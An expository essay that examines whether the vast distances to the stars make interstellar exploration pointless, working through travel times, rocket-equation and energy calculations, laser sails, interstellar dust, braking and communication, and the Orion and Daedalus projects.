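# Is interstellar exploration pointless for beings as small and short-lived as humans?

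## The distances to the stars and the argument drawn from them

Interstellar travel is travel from one star system to another. No human has attempted it, and astronauts have gone no farther than the Moon and its surroundings. Only five robotic probes (Pioneers 10 and 11, Voyagers 1 and 2, and New Horizons) have reached the speed needed to escape the Sun's gravity and leave the solar system. The main obstacle is distance. The stars are so far apart that some scientists and writers have concluded that humans will never travel between them, and some of them add that the prospect deserves little attention now.

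### The scale

Astronomers measure these distances in two units. The astronomical unit (au), which suits distances within the solar system, is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, about 150 million km. Neptune, the outermost planet, orbits at 30 au. The light-year is the distance that light, moving at about 300,000 km/s, travels in a year, about 9.5 trillion km or 63,000 au. *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (Bailer-Jones, 2026) gives the distance to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, as some 270,000 au, or 4.25 light-years. That is 9,000 times as far as Neptune and roughly 100 million times as far as the Moon.

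In a 2007 essay against space settlement, quoted by Boing Boing (2007), the science fiction writer Charles Stross offered a scale model in which one au is one centimetre. Neptune orbits 30 cm from the Sun, the length of a school ruler, while Proxima Centauri is 2.7 km away, a half-hour walk.

Proxima is only the nearest star beyond the Sun. Our galaxy, the Milky Way, is about 100,000 light-years across and probably contains 100 to 400 billion stars, according to NASA. NASA's *What Is a Light-Year?* puts the galaxy's centre 26,000 light-years from us. In Stross's model, the galaxy would be about five times as wide as the real Earth.

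The table below converts the same distances to travel times, first for light and then for a craft moving in a straight line at a constant 17 km/s. This is the current speed of Voyager 1, the fastest of the five probes leaving the solar system.

| Destination | Distance | Time for light | Time at 17 km/s | In the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 380,000 km | 1.3 seconds | 6 hours | 0.03 mm |
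| Neptune | 30 au | 4 hours | 8 years | 30 cm |
| Proxima Centauri | 4.25 light-years | 4.25 years | 75,000 years | 2.7 km |
| Centre of the Galaxy | 26,000 light-years | 26,000 years | 460 million years | 16,000 km |
| Width of the Galaxy | 100,000 light-years | 100,000 years | 1.8 billion years | 63,000 km |

### Voyager 1 as a yardstick

NASA launched Voyager 1 on 5 September 1977 to study Jupiter and Saturn, and the probe has coasted outwards since it passed Saturn in 1980. On 18 November 2026 it became the first spacecraft to reach one light-day from Earth, 25.9 billion km (NASA, 2026), so its radio signals now take a full day to arrive. Earth's orbit brings it a little closer to the probe for part of each year, but Voyager 1 recedes so quickly that it will stay more than a light-day away (Starr, *It's Official! Voyager 1 Is The First Spacecraft To Reach One Light-Day*, 2026). Its twin,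 Voyager 2, took a slower route and will not pass the same mark until 2035 (ABC News, *NASA's Voyager 1 phones home from an awe-inspiring one light-day away*, 2026).

The travel time to Proxima at Voyager 1's speed is a matter of one multiplication and one division:

- 4.25 light-years × 9.46 trillion km = 40.2 trillion km
- 40.2 trillion km ÷ 17 km/s = 2.36 trillion seconds, or about 75,000 years

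Voyager 1's flight record leads to nearly the same estimate. The probe took 49 years to get one light-day away, and Proxima is about 1,550 light-days away, so the trip would take about 76,000 years at that pace.

The trip would take more than 900 consecutive 80-year lifetimes. Writing is about 5,000 years old, so the trip would last about fifteen times as long as recorded history.

The figure of 75,000 years illustrates the distance, but no actual probe will make the trip. NASA did not aim Voyager 1 at Proxima. Bailer-Jones and Farnocchia (2019), in *Future stellar flybys of the Voyager and Pioneer spacecraft*, traced the paths of the two Voyagers and the two Pioneers against the motions of 7.4 million stars. They found that Voyager 1, which will slow slightly to a final 16.6 km/s, will come closest to Proxima in about 16,700 years, at a distance of 3.5 light-years. The Sun is 4.25 light-years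 from Proxima now. In 44,000 years the probe will pass 1.9 light-years from another star, Gliese 445. Stars typically pass the Sun at about 45 km/s, well over twice Voyager 1's speed, so over such periods they usually travel farther than the probe does. Voyager 1 will stop working within a few years, long before either encounter.

A probe could travel faster than Voyager 1, whose speed of 17 km/s is a by-product of the route its planners chose to take it past planets. Travel time falls in proportion as speed rises, so a craft 75 times as fast would reach Proxima in 1,000 years. Bailer-Jones calculates that a 50-year trip would require 25,000 km/s, which is 8.5% of the speed of light and about 1,500 times Voyager 1's speed. Chemical rockets cannot come near that speed, though nuclear fusion or a powerful laser might in principle.

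### The distance argument

The Swiss astronomers Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz, who shared the 2019 Nobel Prize in Physics for discovering a planet around another star, both cite these distances as a reason not to count on leaving Earth. Mayor said of planets around other stars that "we will not migrate there", in an interview carried by The Jakarta Post (*Humans will not 'migrate' to other planets, Nobel winner says*, 2019). Even a habitable planet a few dozen light-years off, he said, would be "hundreds of millions of days" away with present means. The figure is sound, since travelling 30 light-years at Voyager 1's speed would take about 190 million days, or 530,000 years. Two months later, Queloz said the stars are so far away that people should have no serious hope of escaping the Earth and had better spend their time and energy on fixing it (Reuters report, in the World Economic Forum's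 *Physics Nobel prize winner*, 2019). Both men were answering people who treat other planets as a fallback in case this one becomes unlivable.

Their remarks are short and leave several steps unspoken. With those steps filled in, the distance argument has five premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. At attainable speeds, a trip to even the nearest star takes centuries or more.
2. Humans cannot live through such a trip.
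3. No foreseeable technology changes either fact.
4. A journey whose makers never see its end has no point.
5. So matters beyond the solar system deserve little weight now.

The case for premise 1 depends on what "attainable" means. If it means speeds that spacecraft have already reached, the premise is true by a wide margin, and Mayor's estimate was explicitly based on such speeds. If it means speeds that some future craft could reach, Voyager 1 provides very little evidence about whether the premise is true.

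Premise 2 covers two separate difficulties. People die of old age before a long trip ends, and they need air, food, water and protection all the way, which are heavy. Les Johnson, a NASA technologist whose views appear in Centauri Dreams' *To the Stars with Human Crews* (2024), thinks a laser-driven sail might well reach another star. He is much more cautious about sending people, because of the mass needed to keep a group alive for decades or centuries. A small robot would avoid both difficulties, while a longer human lifespan would ease only the first.

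Stross holds a more qualified view of premise 3 than readers assumed when they took his essay as a flat dismissal. The essay argued that space is distant and hostile, and that people have not worked out how to live in the Gobi desert or on the ocean floor, which are far closer and more hospitable. But in a passage quoted by Dvorsky (2007), in *Stross*, he denied that interstellar travel is impossible, saying it would take "outrageous amounts of cheap energy", very efficient robot probes, or something close to magic. He later went further in a conversation with the philosopher Nick Beckstead. Beckstead's notes, *Charles Stross*, record his view that settling other star systems would be extremely challenging for biological humans but feasible with advanced AI or "uploads", human minds that run as software. Stross therefore accepts the first two premises for people as they are now, but makes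 the third depend on how computing develops.

Premise 4 is a claim about value, and the distances neither support it nor count against it. After setting out the physics of a fast trip, Bailer-Jones asks whether arriving within a human lifetime is necessary at all, given that people already benefit from the work of earlier generations. The Voyager mission gives another reason to doubt the premise, since a journey may benefit its makers long before it ends. The physicist Bill Kurth told Starr that he had put a "Uranus or Bust!" sticker on the shipping container of a Voyager 2 instrument, thinking that Uranus would be a fine place to get to. Nearly fifty years later he was still working on the data. Premise 4 is more plausible for a crew sealed in a ship for life, whose position is very different from that of a scientist at a desk in Iowa.

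### Three conclusions that need different premises

People who argue from distance tend to switch between three conclusions: that interstellar travel will be impractical for centuries, that it will never be possible, and that it is unimportant now.

The most modest claim is that interstellar exploration will be impractical for centuries. It requires premises 1 and 2 and a version of premise 3 that covers only the next few hundred years. It is compatible with eventual success. Bailer-Jones holds that a probe to the nearest stars is well beyond present capabilities, but that the most promising ways of propelling one are physically possible.

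"Impossible for ever" needs a far stronger version of premise 3. Somebody would have to show that no technology permitted by the laws of physics could ever get the travellers there. Our present inability to foresee how to do it is weak evidence for this, and gets weaker the longer the period in question. The claim also has to specify who is travelling and how far. Armagh Planetarium, in Northern Ireland, opens a popular article by declaring that space will never be conquered, and calculates that New Horizons would take 80,000 years to reach the Alpha Centauri system, to which Proxima belongs. It then allows that "epic journeys to nearby stars may even be feasible". It permanently rules out only human treks across the Galaxy, a distance more than 20,000 times as great, and doesn't discuss machines.

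The third conclusion, that all this is unimportant now, would follow almost immediately if travel were impossible forever, because nobody needs to plan for a future that cannot happen. If travel is only delayed by centuries, the conclusion needs a further premise about value or influence, such as that benefits count for less the later they come, or that nothing anyone does today will affect what happens so far ahead. Premise 4 is meant to fill this gap, but it is too narrow. Even if a voyage were pointless for those who built the ship, it might matter a great deal to the people who lived at the other end.

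Queloz's advice, on the other hand, depends only on the most modest of the three. A refuge that cannot be ready for several centuries cannot help people who face climate change in this one, whether or not their distant descendants reach the stars. One can therefore accept all his claims about priorities on Earth and still reject premise 5.

The dispute over that premise has intensified with the rise of longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects on the far future. Longtermists pay particular attention to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. On this view, the chance of settling other star systems thousands of years from now could affect decisions today, because extinction this century would eliminate it. With hundreds of billions of stars in the Galaxy, that loss might be far larger than the loss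 of a future on one planet. If settlement is impossible, the loss from extinction is smaller, though still immense. Longtermism does not depend on reaching the stars, since a long future on Earth would also count, and a person who rejects it may still want to send a probe to Proxima out of curiosity.

The evidence on premise 1 comes from physical calculations and the record of real and proposed spacecraft, and the evidence on premise 2 comes from human biology. The evidence on premise 3 is more indirect. It consists of forecasts from past trends, arguments about what machines could do in place of people, and the fact that astronomers have seen no sign of visitors from elsewhere. Premises 4 and 5 depend on arguments about motive and on models that weigh near benefits against distant ones, so measurement can inform the answer but not settle it.

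## Physical calculations of speed and energy

Premise 1, that a trip to even the nearest star takes centuries, is true at some speeds and false at others. A craft that averages 0.01c (1% of the speed of light) needs 425 years to reach Proxima Centauri, while one that averages 0.1c needs about 43. To arrive in under a century, a craft must average at least 0.043c, or 13,000 km/s, which is about 750 times the speed of Voyager 1. No law of physics forbids this, since the only absolute limit is the speed of light. Whether the trip is feasible depends on how much propellant and energy it would take, which physicists have been calculating since the 1950s.

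### The early impossibility calculations

The most famous early answer came from Edward Purcell, a Harvard physicist and Nobel laureate, who argued in the lecture *Radioastronomy and Communication Through Space* (1960) that interstellar flight is absurd. He considered a round trip to a star 12 light-years away, with a top speed of 0.99c, that would take 28 years by clocks on Earth. Clocks on a fast-moving ship run slow, an effect of relativity called time dilation, so the travellers would age only ten years. Purcell accepted all of this but said the problem was the fuel.

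He measured it by the mass ratio, a rocket's mass with propellant divided by its mass without. The ratio depends on the exhaust velocity, the speed at which the rocket expels its propellant. With perfect nuclear fusion, in which hydrogen turns into helium and all the energy goes into the exhaust, the exhaust velocity is about an eighth of the speed of light, and reaching 0.99c requires a mass ratio of 1.6 billion.

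Purcell next considered antimatter, which annihilates with ordinary matter and turns the mass of both into energy, so no fuel can do better. The ratio for reaching 0.99c falls to 14, but the ship has to speed up and stop twice, so the ratio for the whole trip is 14 × 14 × 14 × 14, or about 40,000. A ten-ton payload would need a 400,000-ton rocket, half of it antimatter. At the start it would give off 10^18 watts of gamma rays, about six times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Purcell called this preposterous. He added that a ten-word telegram could be sent the same 12 light-years by radio for a dollar's worth of electricity.

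Two years later the German radio astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner reached the same verdict in *The General Limits of Space Travel*, published in *Science*. Von Hoerner emphasised power. For a fast trip, an engine must deliver an enormous number of watts for every kilogram it accelerates. He concluded that neither humans nor any other civilisation would ever travel beyond their own planetary systems.

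Purcell's arithmetic is right. Phoenix (2015), in *The Cereal Box*, accepts it but identifies three assumptions behind it: the ship must travel close to the speed of light, it must come back, and it must carry all its fuel from the start. None of these is necessary. Robot probes and settlers do not need to return. A ship at 0.1c gains almost nothing from time dilation but needs far less fuel, and a craft pushed by a laser needs no propellant on board. The physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Interstellar Transport* (1968), concluded that Purcell had proved only that nobody can make a round trip to another star in about ten years.

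People were already discussing slower trips when Purcell spoke. The British physicist Les Shepherd had written in 1952 about voyages on which many generations would live and die in space. Centauri Dreams' *A Pioneering Interstellar Text* (2010) recounts that Shepherd saw no fundamental reason why communities could not reach the planets of neighbouring stars this way, though he hoped for something better.

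In *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1963) conceded that a ship carrying its own fuel would need an extreme mass ratio to travel near light speed. He looked instead to Robert Bussard's idea of a ramjet, a ship that scoops up hydrogen from space and burns it in a fusion reactor. Interstellar gas is so thin that a ship with a 1,000-tonne payload would need a scoop 2,000 km in radius. Singal and Singal (2013), in *Is Interstellar Space Travel Possible?*, judge that such a scoop would probably produce more drag than thrust. If they are right, Purcell's objection still applies to large ships near the speed of light.

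### The rocket equation

A rocket moves forward by throwing mass backward. If a rocket of mass m expels a small mass Δm at exhaust velocity vₑ, conservation of momentum gives it a gain in speed of vₑ × Δm/m. Adding up these gains until the propellant runs out produces the rocket equation:

- change in speed = vₑ × ln(mass ratio)
- mass ratio = e^(change in speed ÷ vₑ), where e is about 2.72

A rocket's starting mass grows by a factor of 2.72 each time the desired speed rises by one exhaust velocity. The growth is exponential because the rocket needs extra propellant to accelerate the propellant it will use later.

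The best chemical propellant, liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, leaves the engine at about 4.5 km/s. Most real rockets have a mass ratio below 20, according to Bailer-Jones. A ratio of 20 gives a speed of 13.5 km/s, and raising it to 100 gives only 20.7 km/s. Swinging past planets adds more speed, but the total stays at a few tens of kilometres per second. Scientific American's *Escape from Proxima b* points out that, by a fortunate coincidence, speeds of this order are enough to escape from the Earth.

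Chemical rockets are hopeless for interstellar travel. One would need a mass ratio of about 10^290 to reach 0.01c, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Even assuming an exhaust velocity of 14 km/s, three times the real figure, Singal and Singal find that a ten-ton payload would need a galaxy's mass of fuel for a round trip at 0.001c.

The solution is a faster exhaust. If all the energy in a fuel went into the motion of the exhaust, vₑ would equal the square root of twice the energy per kilogram. Burning hydrogen releases about 10 million joules per kilogram, which gives 4.5 km/s. Nuclear reactions release about ten million times as much, which gives about 14,000 km/s, or 0.05c. Most proposed interstellar rockets are nuclear for this reason, as *Direct Exoplanet Investigation using Interstellar Space Probes* (2017) explains.

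Getting nuclear energy into the exhaust is difficult. A reactor can heat hydrogen and let it escape through a nozzle, but the reactor must stay below about 3,000 degrees to avoid melting, which limits the exhaust speed to about 10 km/s. To do much better, the rocket must expel the products of the nuclear reaction themselves. These are far too hot for a solid nozzle, but magnetic fields can steer them if they are electrically charged. Designers therefore favour the fusion of deuterium (heavy hydrogen) with helium-3, because both of its products are charged. But this reaction requires a higher temperature than those planned for fusion power stations, and the Earth has hardly any helium-3.

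Project Daedalus, a 1970s British study of a fusion-powered probe, aimed for an exhaust velocity of 0.033c. With that exhaust, reaching 0.1c requires a mass ratio of e^(0.1 ÷ 0.033), or about 21, so the rocket starts with about 20 tonnes of propellant for every tonne of everything else. If it also uses its engine to stop at its destination, the total change in speed doubles and the ratio is squared, to about 430. At 0.01c, the same engine needs a ratio of only 1.35 to fly past the star and 1.8 to stop there.

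The next table shows how much Purcell's result depended on his choice of trip. It keeps his ideal fusion engine, with an exhaust speed of one-eighth the speed of light, and the relativistic rocket equation he used. Only the top speed and the mission vary.

| Top speed | Mass ratio to fly past | Mass ratio to stop | Mass ratio to stop, return and stop again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99c | 1.6 billion | 2.5 × 10^18 | 6 × 10^36 |
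| 0.1c | 2.2 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.01c | 1.08 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

At 0.1c, even the round trip needs a mass ratio only slightly higher than those of existing rockets. No real engine would perform as well as this ideal one, but the difference between the first two rows is so large that a much worse engine would still be enough.

Spencer and Jaffe (1962) made this case in *Feasibility of Interstellar Travel*, written at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the same year as von Hoerner's article. Their ideal fusion rocket burned deuterium and needed a mass ratio of 3 to fly past a star at 0.1c, or 9 to stop there. They thought ratios of 1,000 to 1,000,000 were feasible in principle if the rocket dropped its empty stages. A fusion probe could then reach 0.6c to 0.8c without braking.

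*Pros and Cons of relativistic interstellar flight* (2018) is much less hopeful, arguing that even fusion cannot push a rocket of several tons beyond 0.1c. Only a tiny fraction of the fuel's mass turns into kinetic energy, and the engine must expel a great deal of propellant to get enough thrust. The two estimates differ mainly over how big a rocket and how powerful an engine anyone could build, but neither rules out speeds up to 0.1c.

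### Energy and power

Mass ratios can distract from the energy requirement, which *Interstellar travels aboard radiation-powered rockets* (2019) considers the most important problem. An object's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, a formula accurate to within 1% at 0.1c. One kilogram at 0.1c carries 4.5 × 10^14 joules, about as much as a 100-kiloton nuclear bomb releases. Because the speed is squared, going ten times as fast takes a hundred times the energy.

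Charles Stross's 2007 essay, *The High Frontier, Redux*, applied the formula to about the smallest crewed ship imaginable, a 2,000 kg capsule with one astronaut inside. At 0.1c its kinetic energy is 9 × 10^17 joules. Slowing down takes as much again, and Stross rounded the total to 2 × 10^18 joules, which he compared to five days of the world's electricity production. This is a lower bound, as he noted, because it assumes perfect efficiency and a push from outside, so the capsule carries no propellant.

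Stross also considered a ship on which generations of passengers would live, with 200 people and a mass of 2,000 tonnes, travelling at 0.01c. It is a thousand times as heavy as the capsule and a tenth as fast, so it needs ten times the energy.

A ship that had to sustain a community for centuries might well be heavier than that. The table below gives figures for a 100,000-tonne ship, about the mass of a large aircraft carrier. World energy use is now about 6 × 10^20 joules a year, up from the 5 × 10^20 that Singal and Singal give for 2010.

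| | At 0.1c | At 0.01c |
|---|---|---|
| Time to Proxima Centauri | 43 years | 425 years |
| Kinetic energy | 4.5 × 10^22 joules | 4.5 × 10^20 joules |
| The same in years of present world energy use | 75 | 0.75 |

These are also minimum figures, because a rocket has to supply the energy that its exhaust carries away as well. With an exhaust velocity of 0.033c, the ship would use about 160 years' worth of world energy to reach 0.1c, and about 3,500 years' worth if it also used its engine to brake. To reach 0.01c, it would use 3 years' worth, or 7 with braking.

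Singal and Singal conclude from a similar calculation that the stars will always remain a distant dream. Their ship carries ten tons to the nearest star and back at 0.3c, burns 150,000 tons of hydrogen by fusion, and uses as much energy as the whole world consumed in 200 years. But like Purcell, they assume a round trip within a working life. The same engine and fuel could send a ship of about 120,000 tons, 12,000 times the payload, past the star in 43 years at 0.1c.

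World energy use is also an imperfect comparison for a fusion rocket, which carries its energy in its fuel. Launching one would require extracting an enormous quantity of fuel, rather than diverting the output of the world's power stations for 75 years.

Of the early objections, von Hoerner's point about power holds up best at lower speeds. For each kilogram of ship, a rocket engine must deliver power equal to half the acceleration times the exhaust velocity, or the full product if the exhaust is pure light. Purcell's antimatter ship, accelerating at 1 g (the rate at which objects fall on Earth), needs 3 billion watts per kilogram, about the output of three large nuclear reactors.

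A slower trip requires less engine power. A ship that took ten years to reach 0.1c with an exhaust speed of 0.033c would need about 500 kilowatts per kilogram, and one that took fifty years to reach 0.01c would need about 10. For comparison, a car engine delivers roughly one kilowatt per kilogram of its own weight, and a starship's engine also has to push the rest of the ship and the remaining propellant. Bailer-Jones describes the direct fusion drive, a concept that would use a fusion reactor to heat and expel deuterium. Its developers' target for power per unit mass is still far below what a fast interstellar rocket requires.

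Bombs deliver power more readily than reactors, and Dyson calculated how fast they could drive a ship. He could not publish how efficient hydrogen bombs were, so he gave only a range for the debris's maximum speed, from 3,000 to 30,000 km/s. Only part of the debris strikes the ship, so the effective exhaust velocity is at most 750 to 15,000 km/s. The shock absorbers between the ship and the plate that catches the debris also limit its speed. Given the strength of known materials, each explosion can add only about 30 metres per second, however large the bomb. With 300,000 bombs, the ship could reach nearly 10,000 km/s and get to Proxima in about 130 years. Dyson's more conservative design, which absorbed the heat of each blast in a copper shell 20 km across, would reach 1,000 km/s and take about 1,300 years.

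### Laser sails

A craft can avoid the rocket equation by not carrying its engine. One such design is the laser sail, a thin reflective sheet that a laser pushes from behind. Light carries very little momentum, so the push is weak. A billion-watt beam that bounces straight back exerts a force of 6.7 newtons, about the weight of a 700-gram object on Earth, so the craft has to be extremely light.

The final speed of a laser-driven sail, as a fraction of the speed of light, is approximately 2E/mc², where E is the laser energy that reaches the sail and m is the mass of the craft, as long as E is much smaller than mc². Bailer-Jones calculates that a ten-gram sail needs 11 gigawatt-hours of laser light to reach 0.085c, the speed that would bring it to Proxima in 50 years. The most powerful lasers that can run for long periods produce about one megawatt, so one of them would have to shine for about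 450 days to supply that energy.

By then the sail would be far out of range, because light beams spread as they travel. This effect, called diffraction, gives the beam's bright central spot a radius of about 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ the width of the transmitting telescope. A sail pushed by one megawatt of light is 45 au away, beyond Neptune, when it reaches 0.01c. At that distance, a 10-metre telescope sending infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre would make a spot 800 km in radius. The sail is only a few metres wide, so nearly all the light would miss it. A bigger sail would catch more light but would also weigh more and need more energy.

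The laser must therefore finish accelerating the sail while it is still close, which takes far more power. A 100-gigawatt laser would accelerate the ten-gram sail at nearly 7,000 g and bring it to 0.085c in six or seven minutes, over about 5 million km. At that distance, a 10-metre telescope would still spread the beam over more than a kilometre, but an array of telescopes one kilometre across would narrow it to about 12 metres. This is why proposals such as Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send gram-scale craft to the nearest stars, call for both an immense laser and an immense array, neither of which can be built with present technology. The sail must also reflect almost all of the light or withstand very high temperatures. No existing material is both light enough and tough enough, although laboratory work is making progress.

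Sails also use energy inefficiently. At 0.1c, only about a tenth of the laser's energy becomes the craft's kinetic energy, and at 0.01c about a hundredth. Pushing the 100,000-tonne ship to 0.1c with light would take 750 years of world energy use, ten times the minimum in the table. Reaching 0.01c would take 75 years' worth, a hundred times the minimum. The waste hardly matters for a craft of a few grams.

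Sunlight can also push a sail. If the sail weighs no more than 1.5 grams per square metre, a seventh as much as plastic food wrap, sunlight pushes it outward at least as strongly as the Sun's gravity pulls it in. The solar sails that have flown weighed 100 to 200 times as much per square metre. Experts disagree about how fast such sails could go. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Conundrum* (2007) reports that Greg Matloff, who has studied such missions in detail, said sails unfurled close to the Sun could take even large ships to the nearest star in about a thousand years, which would require about 1,300 km/s. Bailer-Jones expects better materials and a close pass by the Sun to give tens or perhaps hundreds of kilometres per second, which he considers too slow for interstellar travel.

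### Gas and dust

The interstellar medium, the thin gas and dust between the stars, contains about one atom per cubic centimetre near the Sun, mostly hydrogen. On the way to Proxima, each square metre of a craft's front surface would hit only about 0.07 grams of gas and a hundredth as much dust.

The harm comes from the speed of the impacts. Purcell pointed out that at 0.99c, each hydrogen atom would hit the ship like a proton from a six-billion-volt accelerator. At 0.1c the equivalent is about five million volts, over a thousand times less. Atoms at this lower speed would still penetrate the front of the craft, typically to a depth of millimetres. There they could melt the surrounding material, and their electrons would give off damaging X-rays.

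Dust grains are a trillion times rarer than atoms but more dangerous, because each is so much heavier. A one-milligram grain, which would be very large for interstellar dust, would strike with the energy of about 100 kg of TNT at 0.1c and 1 kg at 0.01c. Bailer-Jones cites simulations by Hoang and colleagues in which about a centimetre of graphite or quartz protects a craft from all but the largest grains, though the journey wears away most of the shield's surface and much of its depth. Nobody has tested this experimentally at 0.05c to 0.1c.

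Designers can reduce the risk by making the craft long and thin, so that less of it faces forward. No shield would stop the largest grains. A mission could send hundreds or thousands of small, cheap craft and accept that some would be lost, which would not be possible with a single large crewed ship.

### Braking

A craft that cannot slow down gets very little time at its destination. At 0.085c it would cross one au in about 100 minutes, and Bailer-Jones expects a flyby to last a few hours. A craft that went into orbit could observe for many thousands of times longer, and settlers would have to stop in any case.

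A rocket can brake with its engine, but this squares the mass ratio it needs. It could instead brake with a magnetic sail, a large loop of superconducting wire carrying a current. The current creates a magnetic field that slows the craft by deflecting charged particles in the interstellar medium. An electric sail does much the same with a grid of positively charged wires. Neither uses propellant. If a magnetic sail could do all the braking for the rocket with the 0.033c exhaust, the mass ratio at 0.1c would drop from 430 to about 21, though the sail would add to the ship's mass.

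Calculations suggest that both devices could slow a craft substantially, but they would need huge currents or voltages. Each device would measure tens or hundreds of kilometres across and weigh tonnes, even if made from materials lighter than any that now exist. A fusion rocket might be able to carry one, but a ten-gram laser sail could not and would have to fly past its destination.

### Sending data home

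A probe is of little use to science if Earth can't receive its data. After New Horizons flew past Pluto in 2015, it took 15 months to send 6 gigabytes by radio to a 70-metre dish on Earth, at one or two thousand bits per second. Proxima is about 8,000 times farther away than Pluto. Signal strength falls with the square of distance, so the signal from the same transmitter at Proxima would be about 70 million times weaker.

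The power received is roughly P × Aₜ × Aᵣ ÷ (λ² × r²), where P is the power transmitted, Aₜ and Aᵣ are the areas of the transmitter and receiver, λ is the wavelength and r is the distance. Since the wavelength is squared too, switching from radio to laser light helps enormously. Bailer-Jones uses the formula to count the photons, the individual particles of light or radio waves, that would arrive from Proxima:

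| Transmitter | Receiver | Photons received |
|---|---|---|
| 10-watt radio, 1 m wide | One 70 m dish | One every 6 minutes |
| 10-watt laser, 1 m wide | One 10 m telescope | 2 per second |
| 10-watt laser, 4 m wide | One hundred 10 m telescopes | 3,100 per second |

Even at two photons a second, each photon can carry several bits, because its timing can encode information. Laboratory experiments have encoded 10 to 20 bits per photon. But the probe would appear very close to a bright star, whose light the receiver would have to filter out. One detailed study found that a 100-watt laser with a 4.1-metre transmitter could send 266 bits per second to a 30-metre telescope, with one error in every thousand bits. At that rate, sending 6 gigabytes would take nearly six years.

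A craft of a few grams would have much less power. Starlight is too faint for solar panels, and batteries store far too little energy. Devices that draw electricity from radioactive decay produce less than a milliwatt even when they weigh many grams. With one milliwatt instead of 10 watts, the second system in the table would deliver about one photon every hour and a half. Its one-metre transmitter would also be far too heavy for such a craft. A receiving array kilometres wide could partly compensate for the weak signal. Communication is a more serious obstacle for laser sails than for fusion rockets, which could carry an adequate transmitter and power plant.

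The craft would also have to navigate by itself, because near Proxima it would wait eight and a half years for a reply from Earth. It could work out its position from the shifting angles between nearby stars, or from the regular X-ray pulses of spinning neutron stars. A Chinese experiment in Earth orbit has used these pulses to fix a position to within a few tens of kilometres.

### The speeds that physics permits

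Known physics permits a trip to Proxima in under a century. A rocket with an exhaust velocity of 0.033c and a mass ratio of 20 could fly past the star at 0.1c after about 43 years, or travel at 0.05c and stop there after about 86, not counting the extra time needed to speed up and slow down. A laser sail could fly past in about 50 years. Nobody can build either craft yet. Some arguments about self-replicating probes depend on speeds close to that of light, which are also physically possible but would take far more energy per kilogram.

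Premise 1 is therefore false as a claim about what physics allows. It is more plausible for a heavy crewed ship, which has to stop at its destination and needs a hundredth as much energy at 0.01c as at 0.1c. A voyage of several centuries is much easier for such a ship than a faster one, although no law of nature requires it to take that long.

These calculations don't show whether a machine can keep working for 43 or 425 years, or what a voyage would cost, which depends partly on the source of the energy. Dyson estimated in 1968 that energy from deuterium would cost almost a thousand times less than energy from oil or uranium, counting only the fuel. At his deuterium price, the 4.5 × 10^22 joules for the 100,000-tonne ship at 0.1c would cost about $38 billion in 1968 dollars. At the price of oil, they would cost tens of trillions. Neither figure includes the cost of the ship or of the industry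 needed to produce the fuel.

Whether an interstellar voyage is feasible depends partly on the resources of the civilisation attempting it. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, noted that Purcell's 10^18 watts was about a hundred thousand times humanity's total power output, but only 1% of the output of a civilisation that commanded 10^20 watts. By his estimate, the Saturn V Moon rocket had used roughly 2% of humanity's power while it fired. Whether and when humans will have 10^20 watts depends on how their energy supply grows. Dyson estimated that the first interstellar voyages would take place about 200 years after 1968, but he assumed that the economy would keep growing by 4% a year.

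## Spacecraft designs, laboratory tests and flown missions

Engineers have designed several craft that could reach another star in 20 to 150 years, and they have tested small parts of some of them. The best known are the fusion rocket Project Daedalus, the laser sail Breakthrough Starshot, and Project Orion, a ship propelled by nuclear explosions. None reached a working prototype. Voyager 1 is far too slow to be a starship, but it has run for about as long as a fast trip to Proxima Centauri would take, which is some evidence that machines can last that long.

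### Project Orion

Orion began in 1958 at General Atomic, a San Diego company, with money from ARPA, the US defence department's research agency. The ship would drop small nuclear bombs behind it, one after another. Each explosion would throw a burst of plasma (hot, electrically charged gas) against a thick "pusher plate" at the ship's tail. Bonometti, Morton and Schmidt explain in *External Pulsed Plasma Propulsion And its Potential for the Near Future* that such a ship needs a mechanism to turn each blow into an acceleration the rest of the vehicle can tolerate. Orion's design used giant shock absorbers.

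The team aimed to reach planets, not stars. Freeman Dyson, who worked on the project, told the San Diego Reader that he had hoped to reach Mars in 1965 and Saturn by 1970. His interstellar version, which would have used 300,000 bombs, came in 1968, after the project had ended.

The team tested the principle with ordinary explosives. It built models about a metre wide, weighing 136 kg, and packed 1.4 kg charges into coffee cans to stand in for the bombs. The first two models broke up in flight. In 1959 a third climbed about 30 metres, according to the San Diego Reader (other accounts give different heights), and came down safely by parachute. Engineers working for the US Air Force later used explosives to hit sections of a pusher plate and a scaled-down shock absorber repeatedly, up to the full stress the design called for. They concluded the parts could be made to work.

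In *Project Orion*, a review of a history of the programme, Kantrowitz (2002) nevertheless wrote that Orion never progressed to any meaningful test. This understates the value of the model tests, since chemical charges can show that a plate survives the force of the blasts. But it is accurate for the full-scale ship, because chemical charges can't show how the plate would wear under thousands of bursts of nuclear plasma, and no craft has ever been propelled that way.

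The project ended for political reasons. NASA turned Orion down in 1960 and again in 1961, which left it with the Air Force. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which made the ship illegal to fly. Dyson had by then turned against nuclear testing, and he testified for the treaty in the Senate even though, as he told Retro Report, it "meant death to Orion". Work stopped in 1965, and it is still not known whether the ship would have flown.

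Less explosive nuclear engines have a better test record but much lower performance. In the 1960s the American NERVA programme ran rocket engines that used a reactor to heat hydrogen, but the exhaust of such engines reaches only about 10 km/s. Bailer-Jones also describes a fission fragment rocket, which would burn nuclear fuel as fine dust so that the fragments of the split atoms could escape and serve as the exhaust. Its 110-tonne engine would have an exhaust velocity of 0.017c, but so little thrust that even on optimistic assumptions the rocket would take about a thousand years to reach Proxima.

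### Project Daedalus

The British Interplanetary Society, a group of spaceflight enthusiasts and engineers, designed Daedalus on paper in the 1970s. The two-stage rocket would weigh over 50,000 tonnes, about 20 times as much as the Saturn V that took astronauts to the Moon, and almost all of that would be fuel. Its 450-tonne payload would reach 12% of the speed of light and, with no means of stopping, fly past Barnard's Star, six light-years away, after about 50 years.

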